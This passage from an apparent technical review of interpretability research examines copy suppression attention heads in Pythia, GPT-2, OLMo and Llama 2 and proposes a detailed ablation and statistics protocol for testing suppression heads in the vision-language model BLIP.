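The fully trained models nearly always prefer the correct name, but early in training they prefer the repeated one. Accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7 per cent in the 160M model, 29.3 per cent in the 410M model and 36.3 per cent in the 1B model, all within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Dahiya and Blondin call this low point the floor. Meanwhile, the 160M model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text. Accuracy also dipped in nine other 160M models, trained with different random seeds, data orders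 or starting weights, to an average floor of 27.7 per cent.

At the lowest point of the dip, the 160M model's most likely next word was neither name on 98.67 per cent of prompts. The dip is therefore a change in the model's relative preference between two unlikely words, and a user at that stage would rarely have seen it complete the sentence with "Mary".

Dahiya and Blondin trace the wrong preference to heads that copy names. They selected 12 to 22 such heads per model on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats, and $D$ rose by 0.18 to 0.80. They also replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "Mary" with those of a different name. The heads then supported that other name, which is good evidence that they copy whatever name they read.

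### The heads that lower the repeated name

To find a suppressing head in each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. They selected the head whose replacement lowered $D$ the most, then measured what that head had been doing at the floor.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
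| Attention to the second "Mary", at the floor | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same, after training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Output projected onto "Mary", at the floor | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| The same, after training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| $D$ in the trained model | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| $D$ with the head replaced | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.63 |
| Accuracy with the head replaced | 77.7% | 90.0% | 99.3% |

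All three heads attend to the word they write against, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. The pattern is not as strong in every head, since L12H12 gives only about a third of its attention to the second "Mary". Vector lengths differ between models, so it is safer to compare the signs of the projections than their sizes.

Replacing the head removes 70 per cent of $D$ in the 160M model, 57 per cent in the 410M and 49 per cent in the 1B. All three models still usually prefer the right name, so other components evidently contribute much to that preference too. As Dahiya and Blondin point out, a large replacement effect doesn't confirm their choice of heads, because they chose the heads by that effect. They didn't use the attention or the projection to choose them, so those two measurements are better evidence that these heads suppress the repeated name.

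The checkpoints also show that a head can learn where to attend before it learns what to write. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, L8H9's attention to the second "Mary" fell from 0.849 to 0.692, while its projection grew from −1.34 to −4.59. If nearly all of the projection comes from that position, the projection per unit of attention roughly quadrupled, from −1.6 to −6.6, and was about the same at the end of training (−6.7). An attention map from step 3,000 would have looked much like the final one, even though the head was suppressing "Mary" far less strongly.

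### Moving a trained head into an early model

Since these heads are almost inactive at the floor, Dahiya and Blondin asked whether what the heads learn later would be enough to correct the early model. They copied the trained head's query, key, value and output weights, and its own biases, into the same head at the floor checkpoint, then ran the early model normally with everything else unchanged.

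After this parameter transplant, unlike after activation patching, the head computes its own output from whatever the early model gives it.

| Model | $D$ at the floor | $D$ with the transplant | $D$ after training | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy at the floor and with the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | 31.7% → 68.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 29.3% → 89.3% |
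| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 36.3% → 81.0% |

In the 160M model, for example, transplanting one head out of 144 raises $D$ by 1.602, which is 35.3 per cent of the total gap of 4.543 and enough to reverse the model's average preference.

Dahiya and Blondin also ruled out the possibility that the early head already did the same thing, but too weakly. Multiplying its output by 16 in the 160M model only raised $D$ from −0.753 to −0.535. They also pasted in the trained head's output instead of its weights, which raised $D$ by 0.583. Pasting in the output of a different head, which had a similar length, raised it by only 0.013.

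Their control for the transplant itself is less convincing. In place of the one suppressing head, they transplanted eight random heads at once, which closed −4.7, 10.7 and 5.9 per cent of the gap in the three models. But they excluded the 20 heads that contribute most directly to the correct name, which are the most likely to have helped. When they added eight such heads to the suppressing head in the 410M model, the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent. They don't report how much of the gap these eight heads close without the suppressing head, so one can't tell how exceptional that head's contribution is.

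The transplant results also include only $D$ and accuracy. A rise in $D$ could come from a lower score for "Mary" or a higher one for "John". The head's projection makes a lower score for "Mary" more likely, but separate figures for the two names would show which score changed.

Transplanting a head between checkpoints works because both come from the same training run, so a given direction in the residual stream probably represents much the same thing in each. If L8H9 were put into a separately trained model, even one with the same design, its weights would read from and write to directions that represent something else. The experiment therefore shows what a head contributes within one training run, and the comparison between the three Pythia sizes relies on repeating the whole procedure in each.

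### Is this copy suppression?

Dahiya and Blondin show that L8H9, L12H12 and L11H0 attend to a word and lower its logit, and that this helps the model. They didn't test whether the heads attend to the word because the model is about to output it, which copy suppression also requires.

They tested whether the heads depend on early information about repetition. In the run on the original sentence, they replaced the first feed-forward block's output with its output from a sentence in which no name repeats. The heads' attention to the second "Mary" fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in the 160M model, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the 410M model and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the 1B model. None of this drop came through the direct connection between the block and the head, so the information must pass through components in between.

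Those components could include the heads that copy "Mary" and so predict it, as copy suppression requires, or they could be components that mark "Mary" as a repeated name without predicting it. One test would be to remove the copying heads' output from the suppressing head's input, as McDougall and colleagues did with the name movers in GPT-2 Small, and check whether the suppressing head attends less to "Mary".

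### Two GPT-2 runs and OLMo

Dahiya and Blondin repeated part of the analysis on the two GPT-2 models from Stanford, which share a design but were trained separately. They used the same procedure to select the suppressing head, which was L10H10 in one model and L10H7 in the other. At step 1,500, when both models still preferred the repeated name, replacing these heads lowered $D$ by only about 0.002. After training, replacing L10H10 lowered $D$ from 3.41 to 1.48, and replacing L10H7 in the other model lowered it from 3.65 to 2.14.

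The causal effect therefore carries over, but Dahiya and Blondin don't report attention or projection for these two heads. This gap is serious because the selection procedure doesn't distinguish suppressing heads from supporting ones. A head that raises the score of "John" by 2 has the same effect on $D$ as a head that lowers the score of "Mary" by 2. In Pythia, the other measurements show that the selected heads write against "Mary", but in GPT-2, L10H10 or L10H7 could be copying "John".

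The experiment on OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, replaced the residual stream at the second "Mary" in layers 4 to 7 with its value from a sentence in which no name repeats. It did not test individual heads. Early in training, the replacement raised $D$ by 0.045, about a fifth of what the model needed to stop preferring "Mary". After training, it lowered $D$ by 5.1, from 4.4 to about −0.7. The information at that position had evidently gone from slightly harmful to essential. The same reversal occurred in larger Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

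In Pythia 160M, replacing the values with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect as replacing them with values from another sentence (+0.92 and +0.95 at the floor). This kind of replacement shows that the position matters, but not what information it holds or which heads use it.

Dahiya and Blondin conclude that a pattern of development recurs across models, which first use repetition harmfully and later helpfully, but they decline to infer "one shared circuit" for all the models. Their full account, in which copying comes first and suppression later, covers only the three Pythia sizes.

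### Copy suppression outside GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues also looked for copy suppression in several other models, but in much less depth than in GPT-2 Small. In an earlier version of their paper, they tested the query and key weights of every head in GPT-2 Medium to see whether the head would attend to a predicted word. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lower the prediction of the correct name in the sentences about John and Mary. This is fairly good evidence of copy suppression, because it links where the heads attend to what they write.

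McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. One of their suggestions is that these heads form to stop a model that uses the same matrix for input and output from repeating the current word. The Pythia models use separate matrices, so this can't be the only reason. Sharing a matrix may still make the heads stronger, since the strongest ones they found were in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford GPT-2 models, which each use one matrix for both.

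They then used direct logit attribution in several model families to measure how much each head lowers the logit of a word that the model could copy from the text. They report copy suppression heads in models as large as a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters. In Llama 2, they tested only places where the model's top prediction was a word already in the text. The strongest heads were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model, but their effects were much smaller than those of the heads in the smaller models.

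McDougall and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads. Each head would then look weak even if the total were unchanged, since ten heads that each lower a word's logit by 0.2 have the same combined effect as one head that lowers it by 2. They don't report the total, so the behaviour could also be weaker overall in larger models.

The sentences about John and Mary gave a different result in Llama 2. Attributions were smaller still, and the heads did not divide into a group that raises the correct name and a group that lowers it. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models perform the task differently. In that case, copy suppression in ordinary text could carry over to Llama 2 even though the best-known example of it doesn't.

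In all these models, direct attribution doesn't show what removing the heads would do, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation outside GPT-2 Small.

### Same steps, different heads

The sentences about John and Mary have also been the main test of whether a whole algorithm carries over. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the heads that solve this task in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. In the trained 160M model they found three steps:

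1. Induction heads detect that a name has come up before.
2. So-called S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the correct name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of names that are already in the text.

To measure how much the task depends on each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads in question by the effect of ablating everything that could act at that point:

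$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the chosen heads}}{\text{effect of ablating all components that could act there}}$$

The result was above 70 per cent for the name movers and copy suppression heads together, and generally above 50 per cent for the other steps. The values stayed fairly stable through the rest of training and were also high in the larger models. In the larger models, the first step also includes duplicate-token heads, which the 160M model lacks.

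The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160M model, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but performance on the task didn't drop. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help explain this. A list of the circuit's heads made at 20 billion tokens would soon have been out of date, although a description of its steps would still have been right.

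Dahiya and Blondin also list L4H6 among the five heads that most strongly favour the *repeated* name at the floor, which is at step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues find that the head becomes a name mover at just this point. The two findings are compatible if L4H6 copies any name it attends to. Whether it helps would then depend on which name it attends to, and therefore on whether the S-inhibition heads have started to steer it.

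Three more layers follow L8H9 in the same model, so besides lowering "Mary" directly, it may influence where later name movers attend, as the S-inhibition heads do. The drop of 2.66 in $D$ when Dahiya and Blondin replaced L8H9 includes any such indirect effect.

### Why copy suppression can help or hurt

Copy suppression heads lower the prediction of the correct name in GPT-2 Small, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia the heads help by lowering the prediction of the incorrect name. Their explanation is that both names are already strongly predicted when the heads act, and that the heads lower whichever is repeated more often. If this is right, the heads use the same algorithm in both models but have opposite effects on the answer, so comparing only the effects would miss the similarity.

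A head could attend more to "Mary" than to "John" simply because "Mary" appears twice. If it gave the same query-key score to all three names in the sentence, the softmax would give the two mentions of "Mary" two-thirds of the attention together and "John" one-third. But L8H9 gives 0.934 of its attention to the second "Mary" alone, so if it is a copy suppressor, something besides the number of mentions must explain this.

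This seems to conflict with McDougall and colleagues, who found heads in Pythia that lower the correct name's logit. The conflict may partly be because the two groups measure different things. McDougall and colleagues score a head by how much it lowers the logit for "John", whatever it does to "Mary". Suppose a head lowers "John" by 0.5 and "Mary" by 2. They would count it as a copy suppressor, but Tigges and colleagues would find that it helps, because it raises the logit difference by 1.5.

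Tigges and colleagues' selection rule may also matter. When they tested whether the algorithm stays stable, they included a head only if ablating it reduced the logit difference, which excludes any copy suppression head that hurts performance on this task. Their result shows that Pythia has helpful copy suppression heads, but it doesn't rule out harmful ones like those in GPT-2 Small.

Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks in a single model family and warn that harder tasks may be solvable in more ways. McDougall and colleagues' results for Llama 2 suggest that even a simple task may have more than one solution.

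### Repeating one analysis on several vision-language models

Several studies of image models repeat the same head analysis on more than one model, a comparison that BLIP and LLaVA can't provide for cross-attention. The causal effects these studies report mostly carry over between models. Kim and colleagues searched each of their models separately, as did Kadir and Sonntag, and neither group claimed that the head numbers matched across models.

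The details varied more. Kadir and Sonntag's results for Qwen3.5-9B show that the importance of the text position can change even between models that all process image and text together, which is another reason for caution about BLIP and LLaVA.

These studies mainly looked for heads that help. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* comes closest to testing suppression across models, but removing negatively scored heads brought no consistent gain in any of the three models. Wang's cancellers in language models are a more positive example, since their effect had the same sign in all three sizes of Pythia.

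A head's index might carry over to a vision-language model in one case. LLaVA-1.5-7B's language component descends from Llama 2 7B, so L26H28, the strongest copy suppressor that McDougall and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, has a direct counterpart in LLaVA. The questions that Golovanevsky and colleagues used suit such a head well because they contain the correct answer as one of two options. When LLaVA is about to answer "puppy", the word is already in the text for the head to attend to and suppress.

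L26H28 isn't among the LLaVA heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues list. But if it lowers the score of the option LLaVA is about to choose, its patching effect would be negative, and their selection rule would have excluded it. An attention map over the image might show nothing unusual either, because the head would be attending to the word "puppy" in the question.

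## How to test whether a head suppresses an outlier or an object

L5.H3 in BLIP attends weakly to the object that the question names, but this doesn't show whether the head makes BLIP less likely to name that object. The steps below would settle that, and with small changes they suit any head that researchers describe as suppressing something. The experiment on L5.H3 is a proposal. Golovanevsky and colleagues report no ablation, output projection or value swap for this head, so the results below are predictions or invented numbers. The experiment should need little compute, since each of their patching experiments on BLIP took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics card.

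### 1. State the claim and define the target

For a picture of a puppy and a question that offers "puppy" and "goat", the claim could be any of these:

- At the word "puppy", L5.H3 gives the puppy's patches less attention than a stated baseline.
- The vector that L5.H3 adds at that word lowers the score of "puppy" as an answer.
- BLIP favours "puppy" more without L5.H3.

Different results refute each claim, so before looking at the data, the experimenter has to choose which one to test and the smallest effect that would count. A reasonable minimum is a logit change of 0.1, which multiplies a word's odds by about 1.1. Without a minimum, almost any tiny rise will count as support for the claim if the sample is large enough.

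SVO-Probes labels its photographs only with words, so someone must outline the puppy in each one before seeing any attention maps. The rule for identifying outlier patches needs to be independent of the head under test. It could use the length of each patch's vector when it leaves the image encoder, or the average attention the patch receives from all cross-attention heads except L5.H3. If the result changes with the rule, the claim holds only for one definition of an outlier.

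### 2. Select heads on one set of pictures and test them on another

Part of a top-ranked head's score is luck, so its effect on the pictures used to select it will usually be larger than its effect on new ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues chose L5.H3 using 500 items per task, so a new test should use other photographs and, if possible, other object words. Dahiya and Blondin set a good example in *Copying Before Suppression*. After settling on a list of copying heads, they built the replacement outputs from one group of prompts and measured the effects on a second group that shared no names or sentence templates with the first.

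The new items should include questions that BLIP answers wrongly, because strong suppression could be the cause of the error.

The number of different objects matters as well as the number of photographs. Suppose the effect of removing the head varies between words with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and between photographs for the same word with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. With $m$ words and $n$ photographs per word, the standard error of the average effect is

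$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{mn}}$$

If $\sigma_w$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, then 20 words with 25 photographs each give a standard error of 0.071, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.1. Spreading 500 photographs over 100 words reduces it to 0.037. Treating all 500 photographs as independent would give 0.026 in both cases, which is too low. Dahiya and Blondin allowed for such grouping by resampling sentence templates first and then the items within each template.

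*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against relying on unstable point estimates when searching for the parts of a model that perform a task. A report of L5.H3's average effect should therefore include an uncertainty interval and show how much the effect varies across words.

### 3. Measure attention against a baseline

This test measures what share of the attention on ordinary patches goes to the puppy, and compares that share between questions about the puppy and questions about the grass in the same photograph. Flipping the photograph horizontally would show whether the low attention follows the puppy or stays on one side of the picture.

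If the share is no lower when the question names the puppy, L5.H3 doesn't avoid the named object, and the reason for calling it an object suppressor no longer holds. If the share is lower, the result supports only the claim about attention, which may not reflect how much the model relies on a token. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments by Serrano and Smith in which models often still performed well without the tokens they had attended to most, but sometimes failed badly without tokens they had barely attended to.

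### 4. Measure the output's length and direction

A head whose output vector is much shorter than those of the other heads in its layer has little effect on any word. If L5.H3's output is short on nearly all pictures, that is evidence against the second and third claims.

Direct logit attribution doesn't work for BLIP's cross-attention heads, but a gradient can take the place of the unembedding vector. Let $T$ be the score of "puppy", which the next step defines, and let $o_i$ be the head's output at position $i$. The contribution of image patch $j$ is approximately

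$$a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot\nabla_{o_i}T$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise $T$ fastest, including the effects through all later layers. A negative total over all patches suggests that the head lowers "puppy". A clearly positive total would count against the second claim. Because this estimate is local and removing a whole head isn't a small change, the sign needs to be confirmed with an actual replacement.

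### 5. Choose the score before removing anything

Golovanevsky and colleagues measure the logit difference $D$ between the right answer and the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure, but they recommend checking the individual answers as well, because $D$ can rise when the wrong answer merely gets worse. For a claim about one word, it is better to compare that word with a fixed set $C$ of control words that fit neither the question nor the picture:

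$$T = \text{logit}(\text{puppy})-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\text{logit}(c)$$

The invented changes below show how the two measures can disagree about the same head.

| What removing the head does | "puppy" | "goat" | Control words | Change in $D$ | Change in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends suppression of "puppy" | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Ends support for "goat" | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
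| Ends suppression of both animals | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Raises every word | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Including even one unrelated answer in the score can weaken a conclusion. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads that copy the repeated name, $D$ improved in all four models they tested, and each interval was above zero. They also used a stricter score, which subtracts the larger of the repeated name's logit and an unrelated name's logit from the correct name's logit. This score also rose in all four models, but its interval was above zero in only two.

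Probability is a poor metric for finding suppression. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched L11H10, one of the copy suppressors in GPT-2 Small, into sentences with the two names' roles switched. The probability of the original answer changed by −0.022, just short of their cut-off of about −0.027. That probability was only 0.03 before patching, so no head could have lowered it by more than 0.03. The head did pass the cut-off for logit difference. They also accepted heads two standard deviations above or below the average, whereas the rule described for BLIP keeps only those above it.

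Similarly, if BLIP already gives "puppy" a probability of 0.98, ending the suppression of that word can raise its probability by at most 0.02.

Accuracy has a different problem because it counts only the answers that change. When Wang removed both writers and cancellers from the 410M model on the modular task, the average preference for the correct label fell by 0.14 nats, but accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points. For L5.H3, $T$ should be the main score, with $D$ and accuracy alongside it.

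General damage to the model can also distort $D$. BLIP favours "goat" on the goat picture, so anything that makes it less certain will tend to lower "goat" relative to "puppy". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage looks like a recovery of the right answer. It could explain part of L5.H3's patching effect, although pasting in one head's output from a similar photograph probably does little damage. On the puppy picture, damage should lower "puppy" instead, so it could hide suppression but is unlikely to imitate it. This is a good reason to do the main test on puppy pictures.

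### 6. Replace the head's output

The experimenter collects photographs with a puppy, with a goat and with neither, and asks the model the same question about each. The experimenter then averages L5.H3's output at the word "puppy" over the photographs with neither animal, substitutes this average for the head's output at that word in the runs on puppy photographs, and records the change in $T$.

This average keeps any general bias the head has against the word, so the change in $T$ reflects the head's response to the puppy. An average over puppy pictures would give a result near zero and hide that response.

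Goat pictures are a bad source for the replacement because L5.H3's outputs on them may carry information for or against "goat". Dahiya and Blondin likewise avoided single donor sentences because a donor can insert a competing name. Goat pictures are still useful for testing separately whether L5.H3 lowers "puppy" when the puppy is absent, which would help BLIP answer correctly.

If L5.H3 suppresses the object, $T$ should rise by at least 0.1 on puppy pictures. An interval entirely below 0.1 refutes the third claim at that size. A clear fall in $T$ would mean that the head supports "puppy".

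The head may never produce an output equal to the average, so the experimenter should repeat the test with outputs from individual photographs that show neither animal. If the two replacements move $T$ in opposite directions, the result depends on which replacement is used and doesn't support either conclusion.

Varying the strength gives a further check. Let $\bar o$ be the average output from pictures with neither animal, and insert

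$$\bar o+\alpha(o-\bar o)$$

for several values of $\alpha$. At 0 this is the full replacement, and at 1 it is the normal output. If the head's response to the puppy lowers "puppy", $T$ should fall as $\alpha$ rises through 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A single low point at 1 would be hard to explain as suppression. Even copy suppression, which passes many of the other steps, may lack this evidence. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that checks the evidence for copy suppression against a list of criteria, reports no tests of intermediate strengths or amplification. The page isn't fully reliable, since it also lists other models as untested, although McDougall and colleagues examined several.

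### 7. Change only the target's value vectors

Replacing the output shows that a head matters, but not which patches are responsible. To find out, the experimenter can keep L5.H3's attention weights fixed and change only what it reads from a set of patches $S$:

$$\Delta o_i=\sum_{j\in S}a_{ij}\,(x'_j-x_j)W_VW_O$$

Here $x'_j$ comes from a copy of the photograph in which an image generator has painted over the puppy. To control for artifacts that the generator introduces, we use a second copy in which it has repainted an equally large piece of background.

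The experimenter should first swap the values at the puppy's patches, then at the outliers, then at all other patches. Outliers may appear at different patches when the picture changes, so it is safer to replace their values with the average outlier value from pictures with neither animal.

Dahiya and Blondin tested their copying heads with this kind of swap and found effects of 0.21 to 0.97 on the stricter score across the four models.

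If swapping the values at the puppy's patches leaves $T$ unchanged, L5.H3 doesn't suppress "puppy" by reading those patches. It could still do so through the outliers.

One can also test whether L5.H3's low attention to the puppy affects the prediction of "puppy". The experimenter keeps the values fixed, raises the puppy's attention weight to the average of the other heads in the layer, and scales down L5.H3's other weights. If $T$ rises, the low attention was reducing support for "puppy". If $T$ doesn't change, the low attention makes no difference to that word.

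The table sets out what each explanation predicts for puppy pictures. "Replace" refers to the average from pictures with neither animal.

| Explanation | Puppy's share of attention | Output length | Projection on "puppy" | Replace the output | Swap values at the puppy | Swap values at outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes against the puppy using its patches | Any | Ordinary | Negative | "puppy" rises | "puppy" rises | Little change |
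| Merely looks away | Below baseline | Ordinary | Near zero or slightly positive | Little change or a small fall | Little change or a small fall | Little change |
| Inactive | Any | Short | Near zero | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reads global information from outliers | Any | Ordinary | Either sign | Rises or falls | Little change | Same direction as replacing the output |

The last row is only a hypothesis for BLIP, because the evidence here doesn't show that its outliers hold global information. It could also be true alongside suppression. If swapping the outliers' values raises "puppy", L5.H3 lowers "puppy" using information stored in the background. That would be suppression, but the low attention on the puppy wouldn't be its cause.

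If L5.H3's patching effect is positive, as the selection rule suggests, the score for "puppy" will probably fall when the experimenter replaces the head's output. If the score also falls when the experimenter swaps the outliers' values, that would be good evidence that the head helps BLIP name the object by reading the outliers.

### 8. Remove the head together with others

Removing a head can have a small effect even when the head does a lot, because later components can compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost effect. If L5.H3 lowers the score for "puppy" by 0.3 and later components make up for 70% of its loss, removing it raises the score by only 0.09. Detecting an effect of 0.09 as reliably as one of 0.3 takes about 11 times as much data.

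The experimenter can separate the head's own contribution from the reaction of later components by holding the outputs of all later text-encoder components at their normal values. Only the head's vector then changes on its way to the decoder. If "puppy" rises and an ordinary replacement does not, that would support the second claim and count against the third.

L3.H0 is the obvious head to replace together with L5.H3. It attends to the named object and comes two layers earlier, so L5.H3 could be responding to what it writes, as copy suppressors respond to earlier predictions. The experimenter measures $E$, the rise in "puppy" when L5.H3 is replaced, once with L3.H0 intact and once with L3.H0 also replaced. If $E$ falls from 0.30 to 0.05, most of L5.H3's suppression was a response to L3.H0. If $E$ stays near 0.30, L5.H3 suppresses "puppy" independently of L3.H0.

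The direction of patching also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that can each do a job alone. Disrupting either one in a normal run changes nothing, while restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the job needs both components, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Golovanevsky and colleagues only restored heads, so the replacement in step 6 would add the missing direction. For redundant heads, removing them together is the more informative test.

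Results for larger groups of heads can depend on group size. In tests by Kadir and Sonntag, masking the image from the top 20 heads found with object questions and question words gave scores of 0.015 and 0.036 on two picture collections. Masking it from the top 160 gave 0.145 and 0.160. A study that removes a group of supposed suppressors should therefore try several sizes.

### 9. Compare with controls and correct for the number of tests

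The experimenter should repeat the replacement on the other 11 cross-attention heads in layer 5. If most of these replacements raise "puppy" as much as replacing L5.H3 does, the effect isn't specific to that head. Eleven heads are too few for a useful p-value, but the value swap can have many more controls. The experimenter can draw 1,000 groups of ordinary patches outside the puppy, each with about the same total attention as the puppy's patches, and swap their values in the same way. Swapping the puppy's values should have a larger effect than nearly all of these control swaps.

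Several heads that are claimed to work as a group, such as the LLaVA heads that supposedly suppress outliers, should be compared with many random groups of heads matched by layer and by attention to the image.

Whether a test needs correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the experimenter found the head. A test of L5.H3 alone, planned in advance on new data with $T$ as the main score, needs no correction for the other 143 heads. A search through all 144 heads needs correction because, even if no head had any effect, about seven would pass at the 5 per cent level by chance.

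Holm's method controls the risk of even one false discovery. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, the next smallest with 0.05/143, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A test based on rank among random draws would need at least 2,879 draws to reach the first threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict, and Wang used it to select cancellers. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

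$$p_{(k)}\leq\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

All heads up to that rank pass. With $q=0.10$, on average at most about a tenth of the heads that pass are false discoveries. This is suitable for a first search if the experimenter then tests those heads on new data. Wang also required a minimum effect of 5 per cent, which left 11 to 15 of the 12 to 23 significant heads in each setting.

Every extra task, text position or score adds to the number of tests. The search for universal heads in BLIP covered 144 heads, three tasks and two kinds of corruption, for a total of 864 effects. Running every analysis and reporting only the one with the clearest result would invalidate the correction for multiple tests.

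### 10. Repeat on new tasks and models

Passing all these tests on one set of questions isn't enough to justify giving a head a general name. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines three common kinds of evidence about a head: the model needs it, a classifier can decode the relevant information from it, and restoring its output repairs the behaviour on the same prompt. In the attention heads the paper tested, this evidence didn't imply that a head's computation carries over cleanly to another prompt.

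An experimenter could take L5.H3's output from a run on one puppy picture and insert it into runs on other puppy pictures with differently worded questions. If the output suppresses "puppy", it should also do so in these runs, at least when the word has a similar place in the sentence. If the effect disappears, the original result applies only to particular prompts.

The next step is to repeat the whole procedure on MIT-States, where L5.H3 also attends away from the relevant object, and on faces, where it doesn't. If the head suppresses objects but not emotions, the label "object suppression" would still fit, with a narrower scope. If it lowers the right answer's score on one dataset and raises it on another, the label is too broad.

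Testing L5.H3 in another BLIP model fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights could show whether the head keeps its role. In a separately trained model, the experimenter would have to search for candidate heads again and test them on new pictures.

### Adapting the test to an outlier

An outlier patch has no word of its own, so a head can't suppress it by making that word less likely, as it could with an object. A more useful claim is that the head keeps the outlier's content from affecting the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues say roughly this about L0.H11.

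Let $o_{\text{ord}}$ be the output L0.H11 would produce if all its attention were on ordinary patches, divided in the usual proportions. Let $v_{\text{out}}$ be the average projected value of the outliers, and $\lambda$ the attention that an average head gives them. The experimenter compares two artificial outputs:

$$o_{\text{with}}=(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{ord}}+\lambda\,v_{\text{out}},\qquad o_{\text{without}}=(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{ord}}$$

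Both $o_{\text{with}}$ and $o_{\text{without}}$ reduce what the head takes from ordinary patches by the same amount, but only $o_{\text{with}}$ adds the outliers' content. Suppose BLIP normally answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, but 69 per cent with $o_{\text{without}}$ and 62 per cent with $o_{\text{with}}$. The outliers' content would then account for 7 of the 8 points lost, and L0.H11 would be keeping something harmful out. If accuracy is the same with both outputs, the outliers have no harmful content for the head to filter. If accuracy is higher with $o_{\text{with}}$, the outliers hold something useful that L0.H11 leaves out.
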